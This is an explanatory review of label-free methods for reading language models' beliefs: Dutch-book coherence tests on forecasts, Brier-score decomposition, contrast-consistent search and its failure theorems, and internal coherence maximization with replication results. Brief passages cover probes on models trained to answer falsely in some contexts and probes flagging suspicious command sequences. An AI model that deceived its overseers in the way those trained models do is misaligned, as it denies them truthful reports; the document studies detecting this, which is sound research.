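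Making a model more coherent won't necessarily make it more accurate, despite the correlation. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that asks gpt-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove inconsistencies. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

### Language models and stock returns

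The ten checks test a few relations at a time. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the relations among a set of events at once with a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. It finds the largest profit a trader could guarantee:

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The trader chooses the stakes bᵢ, where a negative stake means selling. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. The result also equals the smallest d for which changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

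In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges of a stock's return but 0.8167 to the combined range. A trader who buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the combined one gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 pairs of a stock and a date from August to December 2025. They showed models the previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and they asked about each in a separate session.

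The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models.

The study included neither uninformative forecaster, but their scores follow from the definitions. Always answering 0.5 gives a guaranteed profit of 0.25, which is worse than any model's. The other forecaster assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four ranges and adds these up for the combined events. This gives a guaranteed profit of zero, which is better than any model's. The forecaster uses no return data, and its Brier score is 3/14, or about 0.214, whatever the stock does. It would therefore rank first on coherence with a Brier score inside the models' range.

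Coherence also depended heavily on how the researchers prompted the model. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence fell almost to zero, although the prompt contained no new information about the stock. Incoherence rose considerably when the user mentioned a gut feeling of "around 70%".

### Training a model to avoid Dutch books

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) used the guaranteed profit as a training penalty for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The penalty covered bets on a claim and its negation, and bets on the same claim in two question formats. Assigning 0.5 to every claim avoids both kinds of loss. The model also trained on factual questions with known answers, as did a control group without the penalty.

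On new claims, the median guaranteed profit from negation pairs was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 in the control group. But two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that no longer depended on whether the claims were true, and their accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that the probabilities collapsed either to 0.5 for every claim or to extreme values that agreed with one another but had little connection to the facts.

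In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. He excluded claims about fictional entities, since 0.5 is the honest answer for those. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse, and one of the other two scored 84% on the chain questions, just below the required 85%. He had also reduced the weight of the Dutch book penalty from 1 to 0.3 and begun keeping the best checkpoint from each run, so the Brier penalty may not fully explain the improvement. Four further runs with the weight back at 1 averaged 95% on the chain questions, which suggests that the lower weight was not essential. However, both the Brier penalty and the choice of checkpoint relied on correct answers, so this remedy requires labels.

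Dragonevskiy also measured how far each probability p was from one half, using 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The measure is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model that he had not trained further, had a median guaranteed profit of only 0.0001, but it was close to certain on almost every type of question. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real entities than about fictional ones, as an informed model should be. A user can make this comparison without labels by including questions about invented things.

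A probability can be far from one half without reflecting any knowledge. The fair-coin forecaster gives "A, B and C" a probability of 0.125, which scores 0.46 on this measure, even though the forecaster has no information about any of the three claims.

### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, for example, if it rains on 30% of days with a 30% forecast. Sharpness is how decisive the forecasts are, and it can be measured without knowing the outcomes. Resolution is how much the actual frequency of the event differs between cases that got different forecasts. Forecasts need resolution to be informative, and measuring it requires outcomes.

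Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines these properties:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The first two terms are calculated over groups of cases that share the same forecast. Calibration error is the average squared difference between a group's forecast and the frequency of the event in that group. Resolution is the average squared difference between that frequency and the overall base rate. Both averages give larger groups more weight.

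Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. The last term is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 on 40 days, of which 24 are rainy; 0.1 on 60 days, of which 6 are rainy | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 every day | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 on 40 days and 0.1 on 60, with rain on 30% of each group | 0.06 | 0 | 0.27 |
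| The second row with rain and no rain exchanged: 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The forecaster in the first row always states the base rate. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they are also coherent if it gives "no rain" a probability of 0.7, but they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The second and fourth rows contain the same forecasts and are equally sharp, but only the second has any resolution. In the last row, swapping rain and no rain leaves resolution unchanged but makes calibration much worse. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can therefore detect reversed forecasts as well as uninformative ones.

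The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6. The expected squared error is 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error is not a proper score because it rewards exaggeration, with an expected penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.40 for announcing certainty.

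A good proper score can come partly from base rates. If the scaled stock returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who used that distribution's probabilities for the four ranges every day would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205. That is better than the 0.214 from equal weights and not much worse than the best model's 0.197, yet the forecasts would be identical for every stock and date. To find out whether a model's forecasts contain information beyond the base rate, a user has to compare the model's score with a base-rate forecaster's on the same questions.

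Measures that depend on outcomes are unavailable for questions that have not resolved. Paleka and colleagues published a benchmark of 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. A fair-coin forecaster that understood the questions would pass every check today. Older questions with known outcomes can substitute if those outcomes were not in the model's training data, but new kinds of events may have no suitable older questions.

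## Contrast-consistent search: what its loss permits and what blocks the trivial answers

Burns and colleagues designed the objective of contrast-consistent search (CCS) to penalize a probe that always outputs a probability of one half, but a probe that answers "Yes" to every question still gets a perfect score. A preprocessing step rules out that second probe, but it does more harm as the correct answers become more unevenly split between "Yes" and "No".

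### The method and its two loss terms

CCS works in five steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". The two statements form a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both statements and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and the mean of all the "No" statements from each "No" statement.
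4. Train a linear probe that turns an activation vector φ into a probability σ(θ·φ + b). The number θ·φ + b is called the logit, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.
5. To answer a question, average the probability of its "Yes" statement with one minus the probability of its "No" statement. A result above one half counts as "Yes", provided that someone has settled the orientation.

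The training in step 4 changes only θ and b. It minimizes the average over all pairs of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probability of the "Yes" statement and p₋ that of the "No" statement. The first part is the consistency term and the second is the confidence term. Each has a trivial solution on its own. A probability of one half everywhere makes the consistency term zero, and a probability of 0 everywhere makes the confidence term zero.

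| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Total with symmetric confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that outputs the same number k for every statement has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k². The derivative is 10k − 4, so the best constant is 0.4, with a loss of 0.2. A training run that ends with a loss near 0.2 has probably done no better than a constant, which gives users a rough check that needs no labels.

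The best constant lies below one half because the confidence term rewards only probabilities near 0, not because of anything about truth. Calling both statements in a pair true therefore gives a loss of 2, while calling both false gives a loss of 1. Farquhar and colleagues removed this downward bias by replacing the confidence term with min(p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊, 1 − p₋)². With this symmetric version, the constant 0.4 still has a loss of 0.2, and 0.6 now has the same loss.

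### Answering "Yes" to every question

The last row of the table describes a probe that assigns probability 1 to the "Yes" statement and 0 to the "No" statement. If it does this for every pair, it answers "Yes" to every question and has zero loss under either version. The probe only needs to detect each statement's final word, which is probably the most prominent difference between the two activations. Adjusting the two terms would not help, because the loss is computed on each pair separately, without comparing answers to different questions.

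The subtraction in step 3 excludes this probe. It brings the average activation to zero for both the "Yes" statements and the "No" statements, so a linear probe has the same average logit, b, on both groups. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) showed that the rule in step 5 amounts to answering "Yes" when θ·(φ₊ − φ₋) is positive. This quantity averages zero over the dataset, so it can't always be positive or always be negative.

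This is a weak guarantee. Ninety-nine differences of +1 and one of −99 also average zero, so a probe could still output "Yes" for 99 questions in 100. The argument applies only to linear probes. A nonlinear probe might separate the two groups, because groups with the same mean can differ in other ways.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the means, so it matters how new questions are normalized. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, followed Burns and colleagues in normalizing the test set with its own means. A user who does this with a batch of questions whose answers are all "Yes" can't get "Yes" for all of them. If the batch has only one question, the subtraction leaves only zeros. Canavan and colleagues normalized their activations with means from the training set, which avoids both problems.

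### What the subtraction costs

Suppose the activations contain a truth feature that equals 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and let s be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". A share s of the "Yes" statements is true, so the feature's mean over them is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. Its mean over the "No" statements is 1 − 2s.

For a question whose correct answer is "Yes", the feature after the subtraction equals 1 − (2s − 1) = 2 − 2s on the "Yes" statement and −1 − (1 − 2s) = 2s − 2 on the "No" statement. The probe uses the gap between these two values, which is 4 − 4s. For a question whose correct answer is "No", the gap is −4s.

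| Share of "Yes" answers (s) | Gap on "Yes" items | Gap on "No" items | Mean squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | (no such items) | 0 |

The mean squared gap is 16s(1 − s), so the same loss of signal should occur when nearly all answers are "No". When 99% of the answers are the same, the truth feature's mean squared gap is about a twenty-fifth of its value in balanced data, while the gaps of features unrelated to the answer don't change. When all the answers are the same, a statement's final word always indicates whether it is true, so subtracting the effect of the word also removes the truth feature.

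All-"Yes" data makes it harder to find the right direction. A user who already had that direction could still rank new items correctly using the means from all-"Yes" data, because new "Yes" items would have a gap of 0 and new "No" items a gap of −4. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets, so their results come from the most favorable case.

Canavan and colleagues tested unbalanced cases with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, using correct and incorrect solutions to GSM8K school math problems. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set. With only correct solutions, CCS probes did much worse than with balanced data, as the calculation predicts. But with only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better. Canavan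 and colleagues call this surprising, because the ideal feature should vanish in that case too. Probes that used the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which the differences vary most, showed the same pattern.

The calculation assumes that the model represents all incorrect solutions as equally false. If it treats some as nearly right and others as absurd, the truth feature still varies after the subtraction, and a probe can find it. Correct solutions may vary less, which would explain the asymmetry, but this is a guess.

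Results on a second dataset suggest that training only on "No" items is not generally reliable. Canavan and colleagues asked whether sequences of computer commands were suspicious, so the correct answer for a safe sequence was "No". When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 with either the 8B or the 70B model. A probe trained with labels on a simpler task, comparing numbers, reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. This probe was not trained on the command sequences, so the class balance of that training set could not affect it.

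As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's direct answers, and resampling the training set until those labels are balanced. They warn that the other difficulties they studied, such as prominent features unrelated to truth, could also mislead the weak classifier.

### Two theorems about arbitrary features

Even on a balanced dataset, a probe can minimize the loss by tracking many properties other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach a loss of zero. The proof is easy to follow with an example, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If it does, let the probe give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement a probability of 0. Otherwise, let it do the reverse. The probabilities in every pair then add up to one and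 include a zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the probe's outputs depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any target set of answers, one can construct a new probe that gives the target answers with exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps a pair's probabilities if the old answer matches the target. Otherwise, it replaces each probability with one minus its value.

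For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from one. The symmetric confidence term takes the minimum of the same four numbers (0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8) in both cases, so it doesn't change either. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No". It would stay the same only if the averaged probability were exactly one half. The theorem needs the symmetric loss because the original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

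Reversing the answer to any single question leaves the loss unchanged, just as reversing all the answers does (flip symmetry). The loss on n questions is therefore the same for all 2ⁿ possible sets of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to express them. With little training data, however, the restriction to linear probes excludes almost nothing. If the activations have at least two dimensions for each contrast pair, and no linear relations other than the zero means, a linear probe can produce any split of the training questions except the two constant ones. Scaling up θ then brings the probe's loss arbitrarily close to zero. The probe that a training run finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of the model, the prompt and the training procedure to favor some solutions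 over others.

### How often the probe finds truth anyway

The usual reply to the theorems is that this bias often favors truth. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. They compared it with a supervised probe and with zero-shot prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. The table gives the zero-shot figure for a calibrated version, which sets the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. Fry and colleagues ran a comparison on five datasets and included probes with random directions.

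| Method | Accuracy in Burns and colleagues (%) | Accuracy in Fry and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | not reported | 63.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | not reported |
| Top principal component of the differences | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Supervised probe | 83.7 | 86.7 |

Burns and colleagues averaged their results over five models, leaving out a sixth, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS did better than calibrated zero-shot prompting on four of the five models and slightly worse on the fifth, RoBERTa.

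The accuracy of CCS is less impressive when compared with that of random directions. A random probe scores well above 50%, partly because the evaluation uses the correct labels to choose the better orientation. In the comparison by Fry and colleagues, CCS closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between a random direction and a supervised probe.

Other results are harder to attribute to chance. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and tested it on the other datasets, where its accuracy averaged 71.8%, slightly higher than when they trained it on each dataset separately. CCS also found information that was missing from a model's output. They tested it on the same reviews with a version of DeBERTa that predicts missing words, using a prompt that made the model's output uninformative. CCS was 93.7% accurate, compared with 71.6% for the model's own answers.

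With a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt, the zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than to wrong answers. This weakens the evidence that CCS stays accurate when a prompt is misleading.

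A better test uses models trained to give false answers in some contexts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) found that probes on the middle layers of such models generalized well from contexts where the model was truthful to contexts where it was not. This held for probes trained with unsupervised objectives as well as supervised ones.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that the most prominent feature could be knowledge, but they know of no argument that it will be. On one dataset of topic questions, every label-free method performed at about chance with T5-11B. A supervised probe could solve the task, so the activations contained the answer, but not prominently enough for the label-free methods to find it. Small changes in the wording of a prompt also changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, and when the experimenters inserted words or opinions into prompts, CCS often found those insertions instead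 of knowledge.

### Why principal components do almost as well

Taking the top principal component of the differences φ₊ − φ₋ needs no consistency term, confidence term or random starting point. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method's answers agreed with CCS's more often than those of two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, and that the exact loss matters less.

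Laurito and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Once both have a mean of zero, the variance of their difference is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction along which the differences have high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whether or not it is related to truth.

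Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two loss terms separately on Llama-2-7B. On five datasets where CCS worked well, accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone and 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. They then ruled out the constant answer of one half without using the confidence term, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the activations don't vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone stayed between 58% and 74%, so the confidence term must do more than block the constant answer.

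They found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. Without it, a probe can satisfy the consistency term by choosing a direction in which the activations barely vary, so that all the probabilities are close to one half. The confidence term's trivial answer, a probability of 0 everywhere, was not available in these experiments because the probes had no bias term b, so their average logit on the centered data was zero.

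### Later variants

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with a midpoint-displacement loss:

(λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² is the mean squared difference between the two activations of a pair along the probe's direction, and σ_m² is the mean squared sum. The direction has a fixed length, so θ cannot shrink to zero, which would make the probe output one half everywhere. At λ = 0, the loss is lowest at the top principal component, and larger values of λ give more weight to consistency. The best version averaged 75.6%, against 71.1% for CCS, but the comparison is not fair because Fry and colleagues used correct labels to choose λ.

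They also warn against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. Of two probes on different parts of UnifiedQA, tested on the reading comprehension dataset BoolQ, the much more confident one was only 52.3% accurate, while the other was 97.8% accurate. Confident outputs therefore don't show that a probe has found anything useful.

Schouten and Bloem's method treats consistency as relative, selecting the direction in which the sums φ₊ + φ₋ vary least compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result does not depend on a random seed. The table shows the results for activations at the final period of each statement, with 30 seeds for CCS.

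| Dataset | CCS, worst to best seed (%) | Top principal component (%) | Relative consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 to 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities and their countries | 98 to 99 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92 to 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Movie reviews (IMDb) | 87 to 89 | 87 | 89 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 81 to 93 | 81 | 87 |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 45 to 68 | 58 | 58 |

Principal components nearly matched CCS in the earlier averages, but they failed on the first three datasets. The useful direction was still among the leading components, ranking second for the cities and the reviews and fourth for the comparisons.

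The eigenvalues can also be used to detect, without labels, when CCS may be unreliable. When one eigenvalue is clearly larger than the others, the pairs differ in one main feature. Schouten and Bloem found that the eigenvalues were closer together on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. On COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS seed. Choosing the right direction still required looking at examples or labels.

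Laurito and colleagues changed the mean subtraction instead of the loss. An irrelevant word that appears in both statements of a pair should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other, but a model may also represent combinations, such as that word together with the ending "positive". The combination differs between the two statements, and subtracting one overall mean does not remove it. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and subtracts separate "Yes" and "No" means within each group. With random words added to movie reviews, it raised accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for the top principal component. A supervised probe reached 94%.

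When Canavan and colleagues tested a subtler distraction by adding a professor's opinion to math problems, cluster normalization did not appreciably improve either CCS or principal components. Because the method subtracts means separately in each group, it can also remove the ideal truth feature from a group even when the whole dataset is balanced. This happens if the group contains only positive reviews, so that s equals 1 there.

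*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) avoids this drawback by pairing a true sentence with a false one, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", which makes the subtraction unnecessary. Vicidomini records the activations at the period that ends each sentence, so there is no "Yes" or "No" to remove. He then takes the main direction of the raw differences, which stays the same if the two sentences in any pair are swapped. But writing the pairs requires knowing that exactly one sentence in each is true, which is a form of supervision.

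On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, compared with 0.989 for a supervised probe. On a mixture of two harder datasets, its AUROC fell to 0.638 and the probe's to 0.841. When Vicidomini mixed pairs of ordinary sentences with pairs of negated ones, the main direction was almost the same as what he calls the polarity direction, which captures how the difference between true and false sentences changes when the sentences are negated. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.96. The main direction's similarity to the general truth direction, which works for both kinds of sentence, was only 0.16.

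## Labels chosen because they predict one another

Contrast-consistent search scores each pair of statements separately, so its loss can't distinguish the true answers from an arbitrary set. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) compares answers across questions. It searches for a set of labels in which a base model can predict each label from all the others, on the assumption that such labels follow a single concept. This excludes most arbitrary labelings, but labels are often easiest to predict when they are all the same.

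### How the search works

Wen and colleagues score a labeling with

U = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of inconsistencies)

The first term, called mutual predictability, measures how well the base model predicts each label from all the others. In the second term, each pair of labels that breaks a logical rule counts twice.

A dataset of a thousand items has far too many labelings to try them all, so the program builds one up gradually:

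1. It picks eight items, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, strongly favoring unlabeled items that share a logical rule with labeled ones. It can also return to an item that already has a label.
3. It gives the item the label that the base model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. It repairs any contradictions this has caused. For each inconsistent pair, it tries the permitted combinations of labels and chooses the one with the highest score.
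5. It compares the new score with the old one and keeps the change if the score rose. If the score fell by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and declines during the search.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The order of the last two steps also matters, because a correct label may contradict wrong labels that agree with one another, and the program can correct those before accepting or rejecting the new label.

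Starting with eight labels is a compromise between starting with none and labeling every item. With none, the base model has too little context to infer the task and labels almost at random. When Wen and colleagues started with a label for every item, either random or the model's own first guess, the search often got trapped. The program needed two to four steps per label on average.

### Why identical labels score well

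A toy predictor that ignores the text of the items and only counts labels shows how mutual predictability rewards a constant labeling. Given m labels, of which k are "True", it assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2) that the next label is "True". When all 100 items in a dataset are labeled "True", it predicts each label from the other 99 with probability 100/101. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −1.0. If the labels follow a real concept and a better predictor gives each one a probability of 90%, the sum is 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5.

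| Labels on 100 items | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|
| All "True" | −1.0 |
| Real concept, each label predicted at 90% | −10.5 |
| 90 "True" and 10 "False" at random, predicted by counting | −33.5 |
| Real concept, each label predicted at 70% | −35.7 |
| 50 "True" and 50 "False" at random, predicted by counting | −70.3 |

The constant labeling's advantage grows with the dataset. For n identical labels, the sum is n × ln(n/(n + 1)), which stays close to −1 as n grows. In a labeling where each label is predicted with 90% probability, every additional label lowers the sum by about 0.105.

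With α at 50, adding one more identical label barely changes the score, so the program almost always accepts it. A label predicted with 90% probability lowers the score by 5.3 unless it makes other labels easier to predict. By the hundredth step, the temperature has fallen to about 1.8, and the program would accept such a label only about 5% of the time. Wen and colleagues noticed that a large α can make the program reject too many labels, and they sometimes reduced it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

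A real language model's predictions also depend on the content of the items. Even after 99 "True" labels, it may assign "True" a low probability for an obviously false claim, which lowers the score of the constant labeling. The toy predictor is therefore an extreme case, and a real model should behave more like it on datasets where the content of each item only weakly affects the model's predictions.

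### Why the penalty is too small

Suppose the 100 items form 50 pairs, and the two labels in each pair must differ. A constant labeling that marks everything "True" breaks all 50 rules and loses 100 points. With α at 50, it scores 50 × (−1.0) − 100, or about −150. The labeling that follows a real concept breaks no rules but scores 50 × (−10.5), or about −527. It would beat the constant labeling only if the model predicted each label with a probability above 97%. With α at 20, the threshold would be 94%.

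The paper's formula adds up the log probabilities. If a program averaged them instead, while still counting every violation, the real concept would score higher than the constant labeling, at about −5 compared with about −100. *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (codelion, 2025) is an independent implementation of the same formula, but its documentation doesn't specify whether the program sums or averages. The default α is 100, and the documentation recommends raising α or running more iterations when the labels are poor. If the program sums, raising α makes the penalty even less effective against constant labelings.

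The same arithmetic explains why Wen and colleagues repair contradictions directly. In a dataset of 100 "True" labels, changing one label to "False" fixes one contradictory pair and raises the score by 2 points. But the predictor gives the only "False" label a probability of 1/101, and the other labels become slightly harder to predict. The sum of log probabilities falls by 5.6, which lowers the score by 280 points, so a search guided only by the score would leave the contradiction in place.

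The repair step avoids this trade-off by considering only permitted combinations. However, the published pseudocode also compares the scores before and after a repair. If a repair has to raise the score, the loss of 280 points would block it. Repairs exclude a constant labeling only if the rule requires opposite labels, because the rule "cannot both be true" allows every label to be "False".

### How well it worked

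Without the logical rules, the search almost always collapsed on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. Wen and colleagues conclude that the rules often make little difference to the best result a search can reach, but that results vary more from run to run without them. On this view, the rules mainly protect against collapse, and most of the accuracy comes from mutual predictability.

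The toy calculation suggests why results differ between datasets. Models trained on ICM labels reached 91% accuracy on TruthfulQA but only 68% on Alpaca, so the base model probably can't predict helpfulness labels with much confidence. If it gives each label a probability of 70%, the log-probabilities sum to −35.7, far below the −1.0 for a constant labeling. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

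They also varied the starting labels on TruthfulQA, using Llama 3.1 8B. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, but results varied slightly more between runs. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell moderately, and they attribute the recovery to the program's ability to revise earlier labels. If the score were the same for a labeling and its reverse, runs that started from wrong labels should often have ended with true and false swapped. The recovery suggests that what the base model had learned about the word "True" determined which answers were labeled true and which false on this dataset.

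The next table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on different sets of labels. The reference labels are the correct ones, except on Alpaca, where they come from human annotators. The GPT-4o column is for labels written by that OpenAI chat model, and the CCS column shows the best layer and the better orientation.

| Dataset | No labels in the prompt (%) | ICM labels (%) | GPT-4o labels (%) | Reference labels (%) | CCS probe (%) |
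|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | about 65 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 | not tested |

Wen and colleagues found these results suspiciously good. They repeated the experiments with the correct labels deleted from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on the base version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also added random errors to correct labels until the accuracy matched that of the ICM labels. Models learned less from these altered labels than from the ICM labels, possibly because ICM's errors agree better with the model's own understanding of the task.

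In a larger test, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, then trained a reward model on those labels to score a chatbot's answers during its training. The resulting assistant, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. ICM still depends on the base model already having the right concept. For example, it failed to find a preference for poems containing the word "sun".

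### An attempt to reproduce the results

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy with the official code. Besides the fall from about 75% to 46% on Alpaca, they saw label accuracy on the author gender task reach about 65% and then decline to about 60%. They confirmed with the ICM researchers that they were using the original settings, so different settings don't explain the discrepancy. One of the ICM researchers, Fabien Roger, also worked on the replication. Other researchers told them of similar problems, and the cause remains unknown.

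An accuracy of 46% on 256 items is statistically compatible with 50%, since chance alone typically causes a difference of about three percentage points in either direction. The final Alpaca labels may therefore have contained no information. The accuracy doesn't show whether they had become nearly constant, random, or a mixture of correct and reversed labels. Completely reversing labels that were 75% accurate would have given an accuracy of 25%.

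Shrivastava and colleagues consider it unfair to report the peak accuracy because a user without correct labels can't tell when to stop, especially since the period of high accuracy was short.

The search also takes a lot of computation. At each step, the program must predict every existing label again, so the total work grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four powerful H200 AI chips.

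### Simpler methods that come close

Shrivastava and colleagues then tested whether parts of ICM would work without its score. They tried:

- putting examples with random labels into the prompt;
- enforcing the logical rules on the model's predictions;
- bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the example labels for the next;
- fine-tuning the model on its own predictions.

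On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with correct labels. The example must have helped by showing the format of the task, since its label contained no information. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where random labels reached about 61% accuracy, compared with 68% for correct labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap.

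Fine-tuning a model on its own initial predictions, after enforcing the logical rules, worked almost as well as training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. On the author gender task, bootstrapping did as well as prompting with correct labels when the program also enforced the rules or kept only the most confident predictions. These results cast doubt on the claim that mutual predictability is the main source of ICM's accuracy, although bootstrapping may indirectly increase mutual predictability.

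The comparison with ICM is imperfect because Shrivastava and colleagues took ICM's figures from the original paper, whose prompts ended in an extra space. That space makes Llama models predict a number instead of a word. Removing it improved accuracy slightly when the prompt contained no examples and more when it contained randomly labeled ones. Some of the simpler methods' apparent strength may therefore come from better prompts.

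With larger training sets, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points using correct labels but rose less or not at all using the simpler methods, and repeated fine-tuning sometimes collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether ICM would benefit from more data.

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM in their tests on harder datasets because it was much cheaper to run and gave labels of similar accuracy. In a test on online comments, bootstrapping was the only label-free method whose labels clearly followed whether a comment was sexually explicit rather than whether it was toxic, which was the more salient property. When the target was factual correctness, its labels followed political leaning instead. Bootstrapping is closely related to ICM, but ICM could behave differently on these tests.

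### How much the TruthfulQA leak could matter

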